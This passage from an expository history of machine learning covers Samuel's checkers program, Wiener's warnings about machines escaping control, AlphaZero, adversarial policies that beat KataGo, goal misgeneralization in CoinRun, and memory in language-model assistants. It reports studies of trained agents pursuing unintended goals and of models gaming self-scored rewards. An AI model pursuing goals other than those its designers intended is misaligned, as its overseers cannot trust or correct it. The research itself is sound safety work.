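Samuel found several reasons for the erratic results. When an opponent played badly, Alpha's position improved for reasons unrelated to its own scoring, but it still adjusted its weights. It also tended to credit the position just before a spectacular capture rather than the earlier positions that led to it. Minsky's SNARC had the same difficulty with cells that fired just before a reward. After Samuel changed the program, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six in a second series.

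These results do not measure how much the program improved. Since Beta took over Alpha's weights, an Alpha that improved rapidly would keep facing a stronger Beta and might win only half its games. In the second series Beta adopted new weights less often, partly because of a programming error. The less frequent updates could have raised Alpha's score even if Alpha learned no faster. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable.

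He had a better measure, which compared the program's choices with the moves in published games between masters. If L is the number of legal moves the program rated below the masters' moves, and H the number it rated above them, the measure is

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

A program that always preferred the master's move would score 1, and one that guessed would score about 0. Samuel reported values from 0.2 to about 0.6 for scoring formulas he tried before the rote-learning tests. He did not give figures for the learned weights before and after training, though these would have been more informative than the games against Beta.

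The evidence that the program learned is still good, because its play went from extremely poor to better than average with no change in the length of its search. There is less evidence that it outplayed Samuel, since his 1959 paper contains no record of games between them. Outplaying him also would not have required strong play, as he described himself in 1967 as "not a very good checker player".

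### Stronger opponents

The program is famous mainly for one game, its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM presented as one of the best in the country. Nealey said no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

*Arthur Samuel's Legacy* uses Chinook, a much stronger checkers program of the 1990s, to analyze the game. According to Chinook, the game was a draw until Nealey made a losing move, after which an eleven-move search was enough to see a forced win. Samuel's program later made a terrible mistake that would have let Nealey get a king and draw, but he missed the chance. The game shows only that the program could beat a competent player who played badly that day, though people took it to show more.

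The program did worse against champions. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reports a 1965 match against the world champion, W. F. Hellman. Hellman won all four games played by mail, but the program drew one hurried game over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice.

Part of the improvement by then was Samuel's own work. He had adopted alpha-beta pruning, which skips a line of play once it is clear that one player would avoid it. If each turn offers eight moves and the program examines the best ones first, it can look ten moves ahead by scoring about 66,000 positions, which takes five minutes. Without pruning, it would score about a billion positions, which would take more than 1,000 hours. A program that searches better plays better even if its weights stay the same, so its record against people does not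 measure how much it learned.

In a later draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel harshly criticized his own work. Even players below master level had found ways to lead the program into positions it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had any essential merit.

### The dispute between Wiener and Samuel

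In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used the checkers program to reject Lovelace's objection altogether. He wrote that such machines could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played them found them original. He concluded that the machines had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener's main concern was control. He argued that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only long after it has done it. A machine running a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner with unsaleable bottles before he realises he should have stopped it. Wiener compared this with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until he almost drowns. If people can't intervene in time, they need to be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they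 really want.

Samuel answered in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by following the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

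The phrase "put in" is ambiguous. If it covers everything that determines the machine's behaviour, Samuel was right. Burck (1964) made the same point in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, saying that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and its program. But theorems follow logically from axioms too, and a person can write down the axioms without knowing all the theorems. If "put in" means that the programmer knew it beforehand, Samuel's own program is a counterexample. After 42 games, the program gave the largest weight to a combined measure of mobility and control of the centre. Samuel had written the list of features but had not specified how much this one mattered.

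Samuel's argument about purpose was stronger. He had decided that having more pieces was good, and the program couldn't change that however much it played. This doesn't show that machines can't have a will, because a designer could let a program change such settings too, and Ashby had already pointed out that a kitten doesn't choose its basic goals either. Samuel also assumed that the human will must be either magic or an illusion, but it could be real and have a mechanical basis.

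In any case, Wiener's warning does not require machines to have a will. The broom causes a flood by doing what the apprentice told it to do. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a newspaper article that he drafted in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked for, whether or not they should have asked for it. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even help to explain the danger, since a programmer may not foresee what a machine will derive from his instructions. (Whether a trained system can end up with a goal nobody gave it is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

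Wiener also overstated his case, because a programmer can lose to a program at checkers and still control it. Samuel could stop the program, restore its earlier weights or change its settings by hand, and nothing outside the game depended on its next move. Wiener's comparison with slavery is weaker still. He argued that no slave can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, but a slave has interests of his own before anyone enslaves him, and the checkers program had none.

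The two men never settled the matter. In comments written around 1981 on Wiener's essay *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Two definitions of learning

Samuel described his aim as making a computer behave in a way that people would call learning if a human or an animal did it. Later writers tried to define learning without that comparison. In "Why Should Machines Learn?" (1983), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, defined it as any adaptive change in a system that lets it do the same task, or others of the same kind, more efficiently and effectively the next time.

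Under Mitchell's 1997 definition, a program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. In his checkers example, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won, and E is practice games against itself.

Both of Samuel's methods meet both definitions, at least over a long enough series of games. But the definitions also imply, oddly, that Alpha wasn't learning during the stretches in which it got worse, although it was still changing its weights from experience by the same procedure. People do learn bad habits, and Grey Walter's tortoise still dodged at the whistle after he had taken the stool away. The definitions therefore exclude learning that does harm or no good.

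A growing lookup table is harder to classify. Suppose a program saves the answer to every multiplication it does and looks it up when the same one recurs. It gets faster at multiplications it has done before, so it satisfies Simon's definition. Under Mitchell's definition, the result depends on T. The program learns if it gets the same hundred multiplications every day, but not if each one is new. Samuel's rote learning used a table of this kind, and it did well in openings and endings but badly in the middle game. It is more useful to say what such a program has learned to do, and how far that extends to new cases, than to say, as some people would, that a table only remembers and doesn't learn.

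A sharpened knife has learned by Simon's wording, because the change is adaptive and the knife does the same task more effectively next time. Mitchell's definition excludes the knife because it isn't a program, but a better reason to exclude it is that the improvement doesn't come from experience of the task. Cutting bread makes a knife blunter, and the sharpening would have been the same whatever the knife had cut before.

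A new leather shoe would still qualify, since it grows more comfortable with wear and the change depends on whose foot has been in it. Excluding the shoe requires a criterion about mechanism, for instance that the system must store information about its experience and use it to choose what to do. Samuel's program and Shannon's maze machine would both meet that criterion.

### From Samuel to AlphaZero

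Samuel never found a way for the program to invent its own features, and in 1967 he reported no progress on the problem. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a neural network instead of a weighted sum in his backgammon program, TD-Gammon. It learned by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in a 2017 preprint and in *Science* the following year, uses no list of features. It starts with random weights and the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes in a position and outputs an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and a probability for each legal move. A search uses these to decide which lines to explore. In training, the search ran 800 simulated lines of play for each move and returned most often to the moves that turned out best.

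After each game, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the share of the search each move received. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.2 and the search spent 400 of its 800 simulations on it, training pushes the 0.2 toward 0.5.

The first adjustment avoids the loophole in Samuel's method, because the rules determine who won, and a network that gave every position the same value would be wrong about most decisive games. The second uses Samuel's idea that looking ahead gives a better judgement, which a program can use to improve the judgements it makes without looking ahead. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

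None of its makers could play chess at that level or have written down the weights, so the version of Lovelace's objection that depends on the programmer's knowledge fails. Her remark still holds for the rules, the learning procedure and the goal of winning, which people supplied.

Self-play still leaves gaps like those amateurs found in Samuel's program. In "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by methods like AlphaZero's. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of stones in a ring and then capture the ring. A strong amateur learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had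 seldom encountered such positions in self-play, so its experience did not cover the whole task.

Researchers have since applied the approach outside board games. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's method, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned from its own attempted proofs, which a computer program could check line by line. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model set itself programming problems and then solve them. Running the code showed whether an answer was right, and the model received no reward for setting problems that it always or never solved. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

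These systems can practise alone because an external check, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a computer running their code, determines whether they have succeeded. Learning to write a good history book this way is much harder. If only the model scores its own work, it can raise its score by lowering its standard. This is the same problem Samuel had with counting the squares on the board.

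## Trained game-playing agents: which goal was learned

Samuel fixed the weight of the piece count himself, so anyone who read his checkers program could see what it was built to increase. In reinforcement learning the designer also writes down a goal, but outside the system that learns, as a reward, which is a number that separate code calculates from what happens in the game. Training then adjusts the system's weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely.

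A typical game-playing agent (a trained system that acts) is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible action. Suppose the agent reaches a pit, gives jumping a probability of 0.30, and jumps, and the run then brings more reward than expected. Training changes the weights slightly, so that next time the probability might be 0.31. The expectation comes from a part of the network called the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The part that chooses the actions is called the actor.

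After millions of these changes, the designer can switch off the reward and the agent will play just as before. Whatever now guides its play must be in the weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. Touching the coin ended the run.

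The agent became good at this. Langosco and colleagues then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. An agent that ran into the first enemy would have failed in a different way, by losing its skills.

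An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the right-hand end can make the same moves and earn the same 10 points in every training level. Training adjusts the weights by reward alone, so it had no basis for favouring one goal over the other. Someone who watched all 100,000 levels could not have told which goal the agent had learned.

The agent probably learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin because that goal is easier to learn. The end is always to the right, whereas an agent that seeks the coin has to pick it out of the picture. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent guidance. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

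An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often, and found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it. The coin may have attracted their agent slightly. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, suggests a more ordinary explanation. Its standard agent did only 3.63 per cent better than a baseline, possibly just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

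### Right, the wall or the coin

"The end of the level" could itself mean two things. The agent might have been heading for the wall, or it might just have been moving right. These normally go together, so Langosco and colleagues separated them with an end wall that the character could pass through, a test like putting the lamp beside the thermostat. The character reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

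The critic's predictions pointed to a different goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions for 950 images from various points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. In the runs with the special wall, the critic's prediction was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor moved on.

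This result is a reason to doubt that looking inside an agent will reveal its goal. The character never stopped at the wall, although someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to. The critic is the obvious place to look because it estimates how well things are going.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, which requires keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it already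 had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent could pursue keys that were not there to collect, much as a torpedo can pursue a decoy.

### Making the difference count in training

The simplest remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the tests. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), but varied the range of positions instead. They found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could also find coins anywhere else.

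It is a little surprising that 2 per cent was enough. Suppose an agent that only moves right hits a randomly placed coin a quarter of the time. (The quarter is only for illustration.) Its average reward in training is then

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 2.5 = 9.85

An agent that always gets the coin averages 10 points, only 0.15 more than one with the wrong goal. Whether training corrects the wrong goal depends on how close it brings the agent to the best possible score.

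Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1 maze out of 100, and finding it scores 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training accepts any result within 0.01 of the best, it can accept this mouse. The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible and does not give its probability.

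Their remedy is to train the mouse against an opponent that picks mazes with high regret, which is the best attainable score minus the mouse's actual score. For the corner-seeking mouse, regret averages at most 0.01 over the ordinary mazes, but it is 1 in a maze where the cheese is well away from the mouse's route. The opponent will keep picking such mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible also does nearly as well as possible on every mixture of levels. Existing training methods only approximately minimize worst-case regret. In their experiments, these methods were less prone to goal misgeneralization than ordinary training, but they did not always prevent it.

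The designer doesn't have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. But the opponent can only choose levels that the designer can generate, and the reward has to be right in all of them. Both conditions are easy to meet in CoinRun. Outside games, the situations that would reveal a wrong goal may be ones that nobody thought to simulate.

### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

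The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent prefers A to B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 1 for a black ring and 0 for a blue diamond, it should choose the cross over the ring 73 per cent of the time and over the diamond 88 per cent. Brown and Young fitted scores to some of the pairs, and these correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the others. The training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together.

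Agents usually retained what they learned in the first stage through the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change its final preference. Brown and Young also built a model, partly inspired by theories of animal conditioning, that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. This gives an origin criterion a practical use, at least in these mazes.

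Such predictions may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both groups used image-processing networks in mazes, so even in simple games there is no general rule for predicting which feature an agent will follow.

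### Agent or device?

"Moving right" might not be a goal at all. A rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour, and one could call that rule a reflex.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate the answer, based on Dennett's idea that a system has goals if it is useful to describe it that way. They compare two kinds of description. A device description is a table of responses, which gives the next move for every combination of what is in front of the system and which way it last moved. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually makes the best move toward it, with some errors. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the track that an observer has recorded. If A is the average probability under the agent descriptions and D the average under the device descriptions,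 and the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, then

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

In one test, a triangle in a grid went straight to one of four balloons. The probability of its track was about 12 in a million if it was an agent (A) and about 13 in a billion if it was a device (D), which gives a probability of 0.999 that it was an agent. Any particular track is unlikely, so only the ratio of A to D matters. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that went round in circles counted as a device, and so did one that turned whenever it met a wall. The table of responses predicted this last triangle's moves better than a goal did, though a person might say it wanted to avoid walls.

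Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline, because describing it as a reaction ("heat when it is too cold") is about as simple as describing it by a goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is far from the borderline. It can play well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. But describing its reactions would take an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. Perry would have objected, because he refused to call a fixed response purposive however well it worked.

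Langosco and colleagues built this calculation into their definition of goal misgeneralization. They tested it on artificial tracks in a grid. A track that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and one that imitated a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable for games as complex as CoinRun, so it does not settle whether the CoinRun agent was following a goal or a reflex.

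MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a slightly different question, namely how well a particular goal predicts what a system does. They build a set of models that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They then find the model that best predicts the system's decisions and compare it with random guessing. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

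MEG = average log-probability under the best model − average log-probability under random guessing

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

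The score is higher if success is harder to achieve by accident. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and a perfect player's score for that goal fell. This seems right, because hitting a large target is weak evidence of what someone was aiming at.

But MEG cannot distinguish goals that always go together. In the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so they would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's decisions affect a result only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the result. A thermostat affects its owner's comfort only through the room's temperature, so it would score at least as high for the temperature as for the comfort. The theorem is useful because it lets an observer detect a long-term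 goal without watching for years, but it also brings back Scheffler's problem of too many goals.

### Does the verdict depend on the observer?

A weakness of both measures is that the result depends on which goals the observer considers. In Orseau and colleagues' tests, one triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Its track almost certainly came from an agent if the observer allows for agents that change their goals, but almost certainly from a device if the observer allows only fixed goals. Under MEG, any system whose actions are fully predictable gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of acting as it does, so the observer has to leave the system's own actions out of the list of possible goals.

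Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to what it encounters. They hold that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice, and they call these four choices together a reference frame.

An observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person holding it. Which part of a system an observer identifies as the source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. An observer can also attribute a goal to anything. A rock's goal could be to roll downhill or to convince everyone that it is a rock, and a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour. A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if adapting means changing the response, but not if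 it means changing the rule.

The CoinRun agent illustrates the problem with boundaries. If the boundary encloses only the actor, the agent seems to aim at moving right. If it also encloses the critic, the agent has two parts that favour different things, so it is unclear whether it has a single goal.

Abel and colleagues admit that their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. They also call the choices of frame "arbitrary", which goes too far. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but it has a correct value once someone has chosen the frame, such as the ground or a train, and physicists can convert between frames. Nobody has yet worked out such a conversion for agency. Still, people who choose different frames, and so disagree about whether the CoinRun character has a goal, can agree that it ran past the coin and through the wall.

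*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MEG, and it also finds problems with looking for goals inside a system, because researchers must first decide what would count as a goal. This difficulty is real but smaller if they can name a specific internal state, change it and predict what the agent will do.

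### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The character cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike AlphaZero, this agent has no built-in search procedure. It also has no built-in model of the game, but its network performs three rounds of calculation before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more puzzles if they have to wait before moving, which suggests planning but does not prove it.

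Bush and colleagues looked for two kinds of information about each square: from which direction the character would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They recorded the agent playing 3,000 games, then trained linear probes, simple formulas that take the network's internal numbers for one square and predict what will happen there later in the game.

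The probes did far better than similar formulas that used only the picture of the board. This comparison matters because a probe might otherwise compute the answer instead of finding it in the agent's network. Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with lines of arrows leading from boxes to targets. The lines grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. If the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plan became more accurate during the wait. The agent even formed plans on boards from which Bush and colleagues had removed the character that would carry them out.

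A plan that researchers can decode might still have no influence on the agent's moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They tried to make the agent take the long route by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's internal numbers for squares on the short route, and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The results for the network's last layer were as follows.

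| What Bush and colleagues redirected | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The result for the boxes is more convincing because random patterns rarely produced it. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

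*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a similar network in more detail and reports an experiment that changed its weights rather than its momentary state. On a 40 × 40 board, the original network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. With adjusted weights, the plan spread further and the agent solved the level.

These internal states come closer to Perry's "expectation" than anything in the earlier machines. They concern a future push, they can be wrong, and they help determine what the agent does. Shannon's relays also directed later moves, but they recorded only which way the finger had last gone. The evidence comes mainly from one type of network and one puzzle, although Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different network and in a small version of Pac-Man. It is still unclear whether agents in general learn to plan.

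### What inspection leaves open

The Sokoban agent's improvement with extra time could have had several causes, and its behaviour alone did not show which. By probing and altering the agent's internal state, Bush and colleagues showed that one cause was a plan. They still needed to observe behaviour, because they used the agent's later moves to train the probes and judged the alterations by which route it took.

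Finding a representation of a goal in a network also does not show that the network has that goal. The network in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. The training data did not label the subgoals, but probes could partly identify them from the network's internal numbers, with accuracy rising from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent halfway through the network. These were the agents' goals. A detective who works out where a burglar is going likewise represents the burglar's goal without sharing it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes studying the form of a goal representation separately from its meaning. This is sensible because a network could represent the same goal in the same form and use it either to predict or to act.

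MacDermott and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day reverse-engineer a network to find which features of the world it pursues, with results that would still hold in new conditions. In CoinRun, this could have given a warning before anyone moved the coin. If the pixels showing the coin had no effect on the actor's choices, the agent could not have been seeking it. Langosco and colleagues tried a simple version of this on the critic, tracing which pixels most influenced its predictions. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

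The Sokoban plans show where the agent intends to push the boxes, but not why. It might aim to cover the targets, or only to end the level. In an ordinary level these happen together, like reaching the coin and reaching the wall. Telling the two goals apart would require building a level that continues after the last target is covered, or finding the difference in the network and changing it.

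## Language models: memory and learning after training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Like a game-playing agent, it normally keeps the weights it has when training ends. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each use the same weights for many users. Yet an assistant can use something a user mentioned five minutes ago, and sometimes something from last month.

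### Weights, context window and store

The past can reach a language model's answer from three places.

| Place | What writes to it | How long it lasts | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | training by the developer | until the developer retrains or replaces the model | further training, which can overwrite what the model learned earlier |
| Context window | the user, the model's own replies, and software that inserts text | as long as the text stays in the conversation | starting a new conversation or running out of room |
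| External store | the user, the model or a background program | across conversations, possibly for years | deletion by the user, the model or the operator |

Training spreads what a model learns from a text across a very large number of weights, so nobody can read a fact from them as they could from Shannon's relays. The context window holds the instructions and the conversation so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that information from one call to the model reaches the next only if it is included in the next prompt. An assistant's software therefore sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message.

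The external store is ordinary text or data outside the model. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a directory of files that Claude checks before starting a task. Claude can create, change and delete these files, but the developer's program carries out each operation and controls where the files are stored.

### An allergy mentioned on Monday

On Monday, a user planning packed lunches with an assistant mentions a peanut allergy. Ten minutes later, in the same conversation, the user asks for a noodle sauce. The sentence about the allergy is still in the context window, so the model can take it into account and suggest ginger and soy.

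On Thursday the user starts a new conversation and asks for a noodle sauce again. If the assistant has no memory store, the context window contains nothing from Monday. The weights encode information about peanut allergies but nothing about this user, so the model may well suggest peanut satay. It might also avoid peanuts by luck, or ask about allergies as a precaution. To show that it remembered, someone would have to compare its answers with those it gives to a user who never mentioned an allergy.

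If the assistant has a store, its software can save a note such as "The user is allergic to peanuts" on Monday and put it into the context window on Thursday. The model reads the note just as it read the original sentence.

Whether a real assistant would save this note depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics automatically during a chat, but by default it leaves out sensitive subjects, including health. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives almost the same example, in which Claude remembers a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes if the user has turned on memory for sensitive topics. A user who enables this setting on Wednesday has to mention the allergy again, because the setting does not apply to earlier conversations. On a paid plan, the user can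 also ask Claude to search old chats.

ChatGPT can draw on past chats too, but it doesn't remember every detail, so OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends explicitly saving anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind. It lists dietary preferences among the things people save.

Erasing the fact takes more work than clearing the memory in Shannon's relays, which only requires turning off the power. In both products, the note can remain after the user deletes Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source of the information. It also describes an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source. Someone who sees only the replies could not tell whether a fact was deleted or ChatGPT has just stopped mentioning it.

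Both companies' help pages describe memory as information kept outside the model, and neither describes weights that change as a user chats. Conversations can still affect the weights through later training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, though by default it does not use content from business accounts. Such training wouldn't help with a request made soon after the chat.

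### A memo or a memory

The simplest criterion of memory requires an earlier event to leave a lasting state that affects later behaviour. The assistant without a store meets this criterion until Monday's conversation ends, and the one with a store still meets it on Thursday. An experimenter could test whether the note affects the assistant's behaviour by changing it by hand, as with Shannon's relays. If the user changes "peanuts" to "sesame" in the settings, the assistant should avoid sesame and may suggest satay again.

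Martin and Deutscher's causal account also requires the experience itself to have produced the trace. Monday's remark produced this note. But suppose the user moves to Claude from another assistant on Tuesday and imports that assistant's memories, which Anthropic allows as an experimental feature. Claude may then avoid peanuts because of a conversation it took no part in, like the second maze machine with the copied relay settings.

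A developer can also replace the model and leave the store unchanged. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) notes that deployed agents routinely go through such changes, and that none of the benchmarks it surveyed tests their effect under controlled conditions. If the new model can read the old notes, it will avoid peanuts on its first day, just as a new mouse would have run straight to the goal on Shannon's table. The assistant as a whole, including its store, therefore remembers the allergy, while the model alone does not.

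In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that even "memory" is the wrong word for such a store. They compare it to a diary. Someone who has written a lesson in a diary has to look it up, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. The diary keeper resembles Martin and Deutscher's student, who reads chemical formulae off his own palm.

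The comparison fits some assistants better than others. An assistant that searches old chats only when the user asks is much like the student. An assistant whose software puts the right notes into the context window before every reply is closer to the creature that carries its memory in a metal box. Unlike the diary's owner, who also has another memory, the assistant has no other record of the user.

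Xu and colleagues have a more interesting argument about what stored examples can't do. Suppose a field has 100 basic concepts, which form 4,950 pairs, and that a rule the model never met in training gives the right answer for each pair. The model always answers correctly when the pair is in the store, and half the time when it is not. If s is the share of pairs in the store, reaching 90 per cent accuracy requires

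s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.9

so s is 0.8, and the store must hold 3,960 pairs. With 200 concepts it must hold about four times as many. A system that changes its weights to capture the rule may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is.

The result depends on the assumption that accuracy on new pairs stays at one half. If the model can work out the rule from the stored examples, or if someone writes the rule into the store, the gap can disappear. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they have not validated their proposal on a leading model with equal computing power. They also think external stores are often better for information that is limited in scope or that someone may need to change or delete. An allergy is information of this kind, and a single note is enough to record it.

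### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning happens when a model improves at a task by using examples in its context window, with no change to its weights. A user might write "0110: yes", "1011: no", "1001: yes" and then "0010:". If "yes" means that the string has an even number of zeros, the right answer is "no". But the examples also fit the rule "yes if it reads the same backwards", which gives the same answer. The string 0011 would distinguish the two rules, just as moving the coin distinguished the two goals in CoinRun.

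People disagree about whether the model learns such a rule or only recognises it. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that the original training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. With this and some other assumptions, they proved that a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from examples in its context. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

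*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a related analysis, in which the model's uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 against the right task, and each example is four times as likely under that task as under the alternative. (These numbers are only for illustration.) After n examples, the probability of the right task is

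4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 99)

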